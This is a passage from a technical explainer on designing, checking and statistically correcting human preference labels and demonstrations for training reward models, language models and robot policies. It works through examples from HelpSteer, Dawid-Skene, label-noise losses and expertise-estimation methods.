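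Wang and colleagues used the same data to test which labels train better reward models. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the best model trained only on comparisons got 92.7%. Training on scores first and comparisons second gave 93.7%. These differences are small, and they later stopped using RewardBench, partly because some of its good and bad answers differ in formatting as well as quality. Collecting both kinds of label may help slightly, but neither is clearly better on its own.

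### Ties and strength of preference

If the form doesn't allow a tie, an annotator who sees no difference between two responses has to guess. NVIDIA banned ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. The average preference still rounded to zero on 22% of pairs, and NVIDIA left those out of training. It could identify them because it had at least three labels for most pairs. With only one label per pair, a guess can't be distinguished from a real preference, so a tie option is more useful.

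*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) allowed ties. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT requests. In each pair, a model had written one response using personal information about the participant. Participants chose from five options: either response was much better or slightly better, or the two were about the same. Quality checks removed 151 of the 972 judgments, and 18% of the rest were ties.

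Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later. They picked the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). A second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the changes were not reversals. Strong preferences were probably more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 strong preferences.

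A developer can instead keep the slight preferences and give them less weight. *HelpSteer2-Preference* does this by multiplying the usual penalty by the strength of the preference:

penalty = −m log P

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%.

Groups of annotators may use labels such as "better" and "much better" differently. In the HelpSteer3 data, average preferences clustered around "better" in the parts managed by Scale AI and around a tie in the part managed by another company, Translated. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that Translated's tasks were easier and the responses more alike. A developer who combines such data should not assume that "much better" means the same thing in both parts.

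### Separate criteria and written reasons

If annotators give only an overall verdict, the developer doesn't know whether they cared about accuracy, tone or length. NVIDIA therefore asked its annotators to score correctness, coherence, complexity and length as well as overall helpfulness. The extra scores help explain a verdict, but they did not improve the reward model, which reached 92.4% on RewardBench when trained on all five scores and 93.0% when trained on helpfulness alone.

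A list of separate criteria, often called a rubric, also requires a decision about how much each one matters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learned these weights from people's overall verdicts. A language model first compared the two responses on about twelve features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers then fitted

P(person prefers the personalised response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)))

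where each x is the difference between the responses on one feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. This predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the responses directly. With this method, annotators never have to say how they trade one criterion off against another.

Written reasons are useful for checking labels but have not proved useful for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. Reasons also take a lot of effort to write. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators write 50 to 250 words about each response and another 10 to 50 about the preference, or at least 110 words per pair.

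### Order, gold items and repeats

*UniSRM* randomised the order of the two recordings separately for each annotator. This is better than choosing one random order per pair, because a habit of favouring the second recording then tends to cancel out across annotators. If everyone heard the pair in the same order, that habit would bias all their votes towards the same recording.

Gold items mixed in with the real work can reveal annotators who stop trying, but easy items test only attention. Suppose a skilled annotator has a reliability β of 3 in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula, and an unskilled one has a β of 1. When two responses differ by 5 points, as a normal answer and gibberish might, the skilled annotator is right nearly 100% of the time and the unskilled one 99%. When the difference is half a point, the figures are 82% and 62%, so only the harder items distinguish the two annotators.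 A developer can make such items by inserting a realistic error into a good response, such as a bug that makes a program delete customers who share a name.

Repeated items and response times can help identify careless annotators even when there are no known correct answers. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of visual appeal ratings for images and videos, researchers excluded 16 of 145 annotators. They flagged people whose repeat ratings were unusually far from their first ones, and people who answered more than a fifth of the items in under 10 seconds for an image or 30 seconds for a video. They also removed the remaining answers that were faster than these limits. Together, the checks removed 12% of the data.

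The limit for repeat ratings was 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average error. A limit like this catches people who are much worse than their colleagues, but if everyone is equally careless, nobody exceeds it. The time limits don't have this weakness, because the researchers set them by doing the task themselves.

### How many labels to collect per pair

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels and each annotator is right 84% of the time. Labelling 3,000 pairs once gives about 2,520 correct labels and 480 wrong ones. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority gives about 930 correct labels and 70 wrong ones.

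The larger dataset has more errors but is usually better for training. By a common rule of thumb in learning theory, n labels with a random error rate of e are worth roughly n(1 − 2e)² perfect labels:

3,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.16)² ≈ 1,390

1,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.07)² ≈ 740

If new pairs are free, 3,000 pairs labelled once are worth nearly twice as much as 1,000 pairs labelled three times. If producing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as labelling it once, three labels per pair are better value for the same total budget. A pair of chatbot responses costs very little to produce, but two robot trajectories may take longer to record than to judge.

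However, if every pair gets only one label, the developer can't measure agreement or check the assumed 84%. A compromise is to label 200 pairs three times and another 2,400 once. This still covers 2,600 pairs, and the 200 are enough to estimate raw agreement to within about five percentage points. Test data should usually have more labels per pair than training data, because errors in the test labels lower even a perfect model's score.

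These calculations assume that errors are random and equally likely on every pair. If annotators are guessing, a majority vote of three is no more accurate than a single label, and if they share a bias, it may be less accurate.

### Resolving conflicts and watching for drift

When annotators disagree, a developer can ask an adjudicator to decide. An adjudicator with no more time or information than the annotators only adds one more opinion, but she can add more if she reads both sides' reasons and looks up disputed facts.

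Some items may not have a defensible label. *OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models on recordings of AI agents using computers, discarded 109 of 1,128 recordings because they had unresolved quality problems, rather than forcing a label. This avoids false certainty, but the remaining recordings may be easier than those a reward model will judge in use.

*UniSRM* used a more questionable filter, keeping a pair for the final stage of training or for testing only if the human majority agreed with a label from Gemini, Google's language model. This removes some human errors, but it also removes every pair on which people corrected Gemini. A test made from the remaining pairs can't show whether the reward model has learned Gemini's mistakes.

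Annotators' standards can also drift over weeks of work, and developers can cause this by changing the guidelines. NVIDIA, for example, clarified its *HelpSteer2* guidelines while labelling was under way. Unless annotators redo the earlier items after such a change, the dataset contains labels made to two standards. If developers record which version of the guidelines applied to each label, they can at least compare the labels made under each version.

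Fatigue also changes labels, but its effect should fade after a break, while a changed standard will not. A developer can look for either by spreading gold items evenly through the work and comparing early results with later ones. If one annotator sees 20 gold items in each half, a fall from 90% to 80% correct could easily be chance, but the same fall across 50 annotators would be clear evidence of a problem.

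### Annotators who use a language model

Some crowd workers paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model.

The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers use chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

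These figures are all for written answers, and rates for preference labels could be quite different. Clicking A or B is quick, so people have less reason to use a chatbot, though they have more when the responses are long and technical or when they must write 110 words of explanation.

Annotators who copy their verdicts from a chatbot can make a dataset look more reliable without making it more accurate. Suppose annotators are each right 84% of the time and so agree on 73% of pairs. If a third of them start copying the same chatbot, which is equally accurate but makes different mistakes, raw agreement rises to 76%. The copiers will probably also pass easy gold items, and they may answer very consistently when items repeat. To detect copying, a developer could include a few gold items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong.

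Among the 44 researchers who noticed model-written answers, the most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each cited by 28. Fourteen had seen very similar text from several workers. Five used automatic detectors, but no detector is reliable on this kind of text. Of the 31 who had taken precautions, about two-thirds warned workers not to use language models and about a third disabled copying and pasting. These measures make cheating less convenient but don't prevent it, and a warning may give some workers the idea of using a model.

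### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA took real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. It generated two responses to each request, using different models from a pool of 17, and removed potentially unsafe material. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged the responses. Those who judged science, programming or languages other than English needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency.

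Annotators first flagged tasks that nobody should rate, such as those containing personal data or requiring knowledge of events after July 2024. Three to five people then independently judged each remaining pair of responses. They scored both, chose one of six preferences from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice. They could also mark both responses as invalid. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

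NVIDIA then removed any pair that at least one person had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. It averaged the three and rounded the result. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs, including some with an average of zero. NVIDIA did not use those zero-average pairs to train reward models.

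*HelpSteer2-Preference* used nearly the same procedure on about 10,000 pairs and reports how much each filter removed.

| Stage | Share of pairs left | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 100% | 0.489 |
| Closest three verdicts, no more than two points apart | 90% | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average of zero removed | About 70% | 0.878 |

HelpSteer3's filters alone guarantee a high kappa, although Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the 0.890 measured after filtering. After filtering, the three verdicts on each sample lie within two points of each other, so the average squared gap between them can't exceed 2.7. If people use all six options equally often, chance would produce an average squared gap of 9.3, so weighted kappa can't be lower than about 0.71, even if everyone answered at random. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 is much better evidence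 of how far the annotators agreed.

The filters can also hide a real division of opinion. Suppose five people rate a pair of responses −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest ratings are −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records that the first response is better. Two of the five clearly preferred the second, but their ratings don't affect the result.

### Helping demonstrators give better demonstrations

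Developers can also reduce the number of poor demonstrations by helping the people who give them. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 30 people with no background in robotics to guide a small robot arm through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, which the researchers tested at 140 points. They defined

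teaching efficiency = share of test points from which the robot succeeds / number of demonstrations

By this measure, a perfect demonstration adds nothing if the robot could already do what it shows. Without feedback, people tended to stop too early, only seven taught the robot reasonably well, and median efficiency was 7.6%. Efficiency rose to 13.4% when people saw a map, after each demonstration, of where the robot would now succeed or fail. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference. Everyone tried all three conditions, so practice may explain part of the gain if they began without feedback.

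In a second experiment, four groups of nine workers at a plant nursery each received different feedback. The workers taught a larger robot to pick a plant from any of 100 positions in a tray and drop it in a bin. Each worker taught the robot three times, for up to 15 minutes.

| Feedback during teaching | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Positions where the robot still failed |
|---|---|---|---|
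| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Robot tries the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |
| Robot tries positions the person chooses | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |

People taught most efficiently, and gave far fewer redundant demonstrations, when they saw the robot try the corners and the centre. Letting them choose their own tests helped much less, perhaps because beginners don't know which positions are informative. Efficiency rose by roughly 70% to 80% in the two experiments. Sena and Howard describe these gains as improvements of about 169% to 180%, but those figures are ratios.

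The robots taught most efficiently also failed at the most positions. If the counts in the table cover all three sessions, they failed at 31% of positions, compared with 18% for robots whose teachers had no feedback. The five tests after each demonstration took about two minutes, so people had time for fewer demonstrations. The feedback made each demonstration more useful, but a developer with only 15 minutes of someone's time might have got a better robot without it.

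The robot can also choose what the person should demonstrate. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) started with one full demonstration of a simulated task. The robot then asked for demonstrations from starting points close to the goal, and gradually from ones further away. In a study with 26 people, this took less of their time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method in which the robot requested demonstrations. People also taught better once the robot had stopped guiding them, including on tasks they had not seen before.

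## Correcting noisy labels after they are collected

Some labels will be wrong however well a developer designs the task, and having people judge every pair again is expensive. Developers can instead estimate which labels are wrong, then outvote, remove, reverse or down-weight them. These methods assume that each pair has one right verdict, so they would also treat a minority's settled preference as an error.

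### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose Ana is right on 90% of pairs, while Ben and Chloe are right on 60% each. Ana picks summary A, and the other two pick B. A majority vote gives B. But if the three make mistakes independently and either summary was equally likely to be better, the probability of these votes is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better

The probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. Over many pairs, the majority vote of the three annotators is right 79% of the time, so the developer would get more accurate labels by ignoring Ben and Chloe.

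The same calculation works as a weighted vote in which an annotator with accuracy p has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Ana's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so outvoting her would take six people like Ben. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the other summary.

If each vote were weighted by the annotator's accuracy, Ben and Chloe's combined weight of 1.2 would still exceed Ana's 0.9. A similar effect may explain why, in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), a simple reliability-weighted vote was exactly as accurate as a majority vote when each item had three votes.

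Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the accuracies and the right verdicts together:

1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a first guess.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often she matches these guesses.
3. Use the accuracies to recalculate the probability that each verdict is right, as in Ana's case.
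4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain verdicts in proportion to their probability, until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work without an answer key. With three annotators, though, the three rates at which they agree are enough to calculate their accuracies. If A and B are equally likely to be better and errors are independent, then

(2p_Ana − 1)² = (2a_Ana,Ben − 1)(2a_Ana,Chloe − 1) / (2a_Ben,Chloe − 1)

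where each a is the share of pairs on which two people agree. Ana would agree with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and they would agree with each other on 52%. The formula then gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which puts Ana's accuracy at 90%.

The estimate needs a lot of shared pairs. With 600, Ben and Chloe could easily agree on 54% instead of 52% by chance, and Ana's estimated accuracy would fall to 78%. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which many combinations of accuracies would fit. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method on two language models that classified code comments, and started it from 400 human labels to get around this problem.

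The full Dawid-Skene method gives each annotator a separate error rate for every true label. This helps when people judge whether a robot succeeded, since someone may overlook failures but never report one that didn't happen. In the product-name study, which used simulated votes, Dawid-Skene recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote. The gain was 9 to 11 points when annotators missed items more often than they wrongly included them, and only about 3 points when none of the annotators was adversarial.

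Separate error rates for A and B matter less in preference data, because the two labels are interchangeable when the order is random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which gives each annotator one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD probably suits preference data better, since people make more mistakes on close pairs.

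### Finding suspect labels with trained models

Large preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so developers can't combine votes from several annotators. They can instead use trained models to check the labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Some methods use GPT-4o as a judge, and others use reward models. A few ignore the labels and select pairs by the quality of the request or response.

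To compare them, Yeh and Li trained a language model with eight billion parameters on each cleaned dataset. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, and a response's score is

β log(probability of the response now / probability before this training)

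where β is a constant. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the average score when the developer removes the suspect pairs, followed by the score when the developer reverses their labels.

| How the method finds suspect labels | Anthropic's 2022 data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
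| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Models trained on the same data give the chosen response too small a lead | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six public reward models disagree with the label | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree with the label | **7.29** / 7.01 | **4.25** / 4.03 | **8.48** / 3.18 | **6.83** / 5.46 |

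Only one of the 13 cleaning methods raised the score on all four datasets. It removed the pairs whose labels most of the six reward models disagreed with. More than half the combinations of method and dataset scored lower than no cleaning.

Removing pairs worked better than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Reversing the label doesn't improve a pair whose request is poor, and Yeh and Li found many such requests when they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority of reward models had disputed. Some were just greetings, for example, or asked for product descriptions without giving any information about the products.

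Reversing flagged labels reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated careless clicks on 5% or 10% of labels, all on easy pairs. Two detection methods found nearly every wrong label, but only 18% to 37% of the labels they flagged were wrong. Even at 37%, reversing 100 flagged labels would correct 37 and make 63 correct labels wrong.

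A developer can do better by acting only when the models are confident. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models and measured how much they disagreed with one another. On the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, their average verdict was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. Suppose an annotator is right 84% of the time and makes independent errors. If the models contradict her, the probability that her label is wrong is

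(0.92 × 0.16) / (0.92 × 0.16 + 0.08 × 0.84) = 0.69

on the comparisons where the models agree most, and 0.22 where they agree least. Reversing the label is reasonable in the first case and a mistake in the second. These accuracies measure how well the five models matched another model that the researchers treated as the truth, so they may be lower against careful human judgement.

Yeh and Li's results have a similar weakness. The best-performing method keeps pairs on which reward models agree with the label, and another reward model scores the result. If reward models share a bias toward long or neatly formatted answers, the cleaning would strengthen that bias and raise the score. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers, and its judgments had high agreement with human ones on the 50 examples they checked, all from one dataset.

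Some of the scores are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels all six reward models disagreed with halved the score. Removing every pair whose label most of the models disagreed with, a larger set that includes all of those pairs, raised it by a third.

The best method raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset, and in 11 of 16 combinations when Yeh and Li tried four other language models. Three of the five that showed no improvement were on HelpSteer2, perhaps because NVIDIA had already filtered out its most disputed pairs.

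How many labels to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30%, but when they tested two methods on four datasets, removing 10% gave the highest average score in four of the eight cases. They had no ground-truth labels, so they could not measure how many correct labels each method discarded.

Developers can also give the model that checks the labels more context. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models relabelled pairs using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set.

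### Training losses that allow for flipped labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong may still know roughly how many are. Call that share the flip rate, e. Let L(y) be the usual penalty for the recorded label, −log P, and L(y′) the penalty if the label were reversed. Two adjusted penalties use e:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(y) + e L(y′)

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(y) − e L(y′)] / (1 − 2e)

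The smoothed loss treats every label as slightly doubtful. If e is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.9, the ordinary penalty is 0.11 and the smoothed one is 0.54. The smoothed penalty for this label is lowest at a probability of 0.8, so a single label can't make the model certain.

The corrected loss is designed to cancel the flips on average. A label is right with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the expected penalty is

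[(1 − e)² L(true) − e(1 − e) L(false) + e(1 − e) L(false) − e² L(true)] / (1 − 2e) = L(true)

The terms for the false label cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. So with enough labels, training on the noisy data has the same target as training on clean data.

Suppose everyone would prefer response A if they judged carefully, but a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. Ordinary training pushes the model towards a probability of 80% for A, the smoothed loss towards 68%, and the corrected loss towards 100%. Smoothing makes the model more cautious, which can stop a large network from memorising individual mistakes, but it does not undo the noise.

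Ordinary training adjusts the scores with a strength of 1 − P. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smoothed loss subtracts e from this strength, while the corrected loss adds e / (1 − 2e). With e at 0.2, the corrected loss adds 0.33 to every adjustment, so it keeps pushing the scores apart even when the model is nearly certain. It also pushes just as hard on wrong labels.

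Both losses require the flip rate e in advance. Labeling the same items more than once can give an estimate, but it misses mistakes that annotators make consistently. Overestimating e is risky with the corrected loss. If a tenth of the labels are flipped and the developer assumes a fifth, training can lower the loss without limit by making the model more and more certain.

They also assume that the flip rate e is the same for every pair. Random flips at a constant rate shrink the difference between two responses' scores without changing which is higher, but flips that depend on content can reverse the order. Suppose annotators always choose correctly when the better response is longer, but pick the wrong response 60% of the time when it is shorter. Most labels on the second kind of pair are then wrong, and no single flip rate below one half can correct them.

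In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, label flips that depended on an irrelevant feature could pull the learned preferences in the wrong direction. The paper's robust method reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, and none of the methods recovered the right direction at a flip rate of 40%.

Xu and colleagues tested the losses on label flips that depended on features such as response length. They trained a small language model on UltraFeedback and measured how often it preferred the better response in clean test data.

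| Training loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Smoothed | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Corrected | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The corrected loss beat ordinary training at every flip rate up to 30%, but at 40% it was worse. The last row is their own method, FA-DPO. It predicts a flip rate for each pair from features of the responses and uses the penalty

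−log[(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)]

Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with e fixed at 5%. FA-DPO alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model.

The experiment favours FA-DPO because the researchers chose which labels to flip using the same type of formula that FA-DPO uses to predict flips, and flipped every label that scored above a threshold. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a tidy rule. FA-DPO's features also don't include which response won. It can learn that annotators make more mistakes when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that the mistakes usually favour the longer one. It would therefore treat labels favouring the long response and the short one as equally doubtful.

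### Learning reliability during training

A developer can estimate each annotator's reliability while the system learns, instead of fixing the flip rate beforehand. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this for simulated walking and running robots. In each round of feedback, every annotator labels the same pairs of clips. The method measures how strongly each annotator's votes vary with everyone else's, then computes a weight for each person from the full table of these measurements (using its leading eigenvector). The principle is the same as calculating Ana's accuracy from three agreement rates. The weighted votes then train the reward model, and the robot practises before the next round.

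Chhan and colleagues tested the weights on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, most of whom were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when some people were much more accurate than others. In a crowd where the gain was about four points, the robots also performed better after training on the weighted votes, though the researchers left out the two best and two worst of ten runs.

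The weights can also reveal a group that wants something different, which a developer who looks only at the weighted verdict would miss. In one test, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero. Once the robot learned to do both at once, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

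Crowd-PrefRL needs every annotator to label every pair, which would be too expensive for most text datasets. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this by comparing annotators with the language model in training. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, and P is the model's current probability that the response she picked is better. The confidence in her label is

w = P η_k / [P η_k + (1 − P)(1 − η_k)]

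Suppose the annotator's reliability is 0.8. If the model gives her choice a probability of 0.3, w is 0.63. If the probability is 0.05, w is 0.17. The training penalty is w L(y) + (1 − w) L(y′), which is the smoothed loss with a separate flip rate for each label. When w is below one half, the reversed label gets more weight than the one she chose. Her reliability then moves towards the average w of her recent labels, and the cycle repeats.

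Cao and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. This was the largest length-corrected gain in their main experiments, but the same model gained only 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points with other starting reliabilities or update speeds. RE-PO beat label smoothing in six of eight length-corrected comparisons.

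Those experiments used data that did not identify annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one person. MultiPref, whose training data came from 227 people, is a better test of learning about annotators. On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with a Llama model. But a higher win rate doesn't confirm that the people RE-PO gave less weight to were careless. Some may have had different tastes, since such differences are common in MultiPref.

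Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences, but a developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. They also tested the estimates on a model that did not meet this condition. They added known amounts of noise to one copy of a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the amount added. The noise was random, so the experiment did not test consistent mistakes. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

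The same idea works for feedback on single actions. In Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated trainers mark a system's actions as right or wrong while the system also learns from an ordinary reward. If a trainer is right with probability C, each net "right" mark multiplies the odds in favour of an action by C / (1 − C). The factor is 4 for a trainer who is right 80% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60%. The method keeps a range of plausible values for C instead of a single estimate, which is safer when a trainer has given only a few marks.

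### Estimating the skill of demonstrators

Demonstrations don't come with verdicts to reweight, but a developer usually knows who recorded each one. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to learn a policy and the demonstrators' skill at the same time. Their method, ILEED, describes each situation by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by the skills they have. The match between the two gives an expertise ρ from 0 to 1. When there is a fixed list of N actions, the demonstrator's probability of choosing action a is

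ρ × (probability of a under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / N

Suppose a driver can turn left, turn right, go straight or stop, and turning left is best. With an expertise of 0.6, she turns left 70% of the time and chooses each of the other actions 10% of the time. For robot arms, whose movements vary continuously, lower expertise means a wider spread of movements around the best one.

Training adjusts the policy and each person's estimated expertise together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. If one person acts unpredictably where others act alike, the method lowers its estimate of that person's expertise, and their actions influence the policy less. If everyone's estimated expertise is 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

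Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on the RoboMimic task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, without giving it the operators' grades. The figures for behaviour cloning with memory come from Mandlekar and colleagues.

| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better together | 73.3% | 77.3% |
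| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED outperformed behaviour cloning in six of the seven combinations tested, and its average gain across all seven was 4.8 percentage points. It showed no gain on the full dataset, which had the widest range of operators. Each result comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

ILEED also estimated expertise from chess endgames by human players, who were divided into five groups by rating. Its estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although it had no access to the ratings or the rules of chess. The top two groups differed by only 0.0001, so these estimates would be of little use for ranking individual players.

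Estimating skill separately for each situation did not improve results in the RoboMimic and chess experiments, or in the first experiments on simulated grids. It helped only in a test designed around uneven skills, where three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks, such as crossing a strip of lava, and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were good at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

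ILEED treats poor demonstrators as experts whose actions are partly random. This assumption suited a simulated test on a grid with moving obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random, so they had no common habit to copy. ILEED scored 0.91 on this test, while behaviour cloning scored 0.18. Real beginners, however, often make the same mistakes. If nine out of ten people wiping a table skipped the same corner, ILEED would treat those nine as the experts.

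Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) criticise ILEED for this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their later method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator a bias and a level of precision. One driver might value speed too highly and another might be too cautious, and each could follow that aim precisely or imprecisely. IRLEED estimates a common reward, giving more weight to more precise demonstrators. Opposite biases can cancel out in this estimate. But if every driver overestimates the traffic on the motorway, a common reward that penalises motorways fits their driving just as well as a correct reward plus the same bias for each driver.

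### Shared errors and lone experts

All these methods judge people by whether they are consistent with other people or with a model. Suppose Ana now picks the better summary 95% of the time, while Ben and Chloe pick the longer one 95% of the time, regardless of quality. If the longer summary is better in 60% of pairs, Ben and Chloe are right only 59% of the time. They agree with each other on 90.5% of pairs and with Ana on 58.1%. The formula that found Ana's accuracy earlier now gives

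Ana: 59%

Ben and Chloe: 95%

It gets the accuracies backwards, because the votes don't show whether Ben and Chloe are both responding to quality or to length. A language model that has learned to favour long answers would make the same error when cleaning the data, and RE-PO would lower its estimate of Ana's reliability because Ana's labels contradict the model.

Some newer methods try to separate shared bias from accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites one from 2025, CARE, that models correlations between AI judges without any labelled items. Such a method has to assume something about what the shared bias looks like, since either shared bias or accuracy could explain Ben and Chloe's votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* instead uses a limited number of items with trusted labels to adjust each judge.

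This wouldn't take many items for Ana, Ben and Chloe. On 20 gold items with the same mix of long and short winners, Ana should get about 19 right, and Ben and Chloe about 12 each.

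## Testing quality judgements by training on them

A handful of gold items can show that Ana judges summaries well, but not that a model improves when the developer removes the summaries she rates poorly. To find out, the developer can train one policy on all the data and another on the data without the items judged bad, then run both and compare their returns. Annotators who share a bias can't pass this test just by agreeing with each other. The test is easiest in robotics, where researchers can count how often the robot succeeds. Roboticists call removing demonstrations before training "curation".

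Removing demonstrations changes their number as well as their average quality, so a developer needs to compare the filtered set with both a random subset of the same size and the full set. Hejna and colleagues did this when teaching a robot arm to put a pen in a cup. Half of their demonstrations were deliberately bad. They trained one policy on the half with the highest automatic quality scores, one on a random half and one on everything. The policy trained on the high-scoring half did much better than the one trained on the random half, so the scores distinguished better demonstrations from worse ones. But the policy trained on everything did slightly better than both, so the low-scoring demonstrations were worth keeping. Hejna and colleagues suggest that in this harder task even poor demonstrations helped the network learn to interpret camera images.

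Chance also affects measured success rates. If two policies each succeed about 60% of the time and a researcher runs each one 30 times, their measured rates can easily differ by up to 25 percentage points. With 256 runs each, this falls to about 8 points. Training results also vary by chance, so careful researchers repeat the training several times.

### Grips that a robot cannot copy

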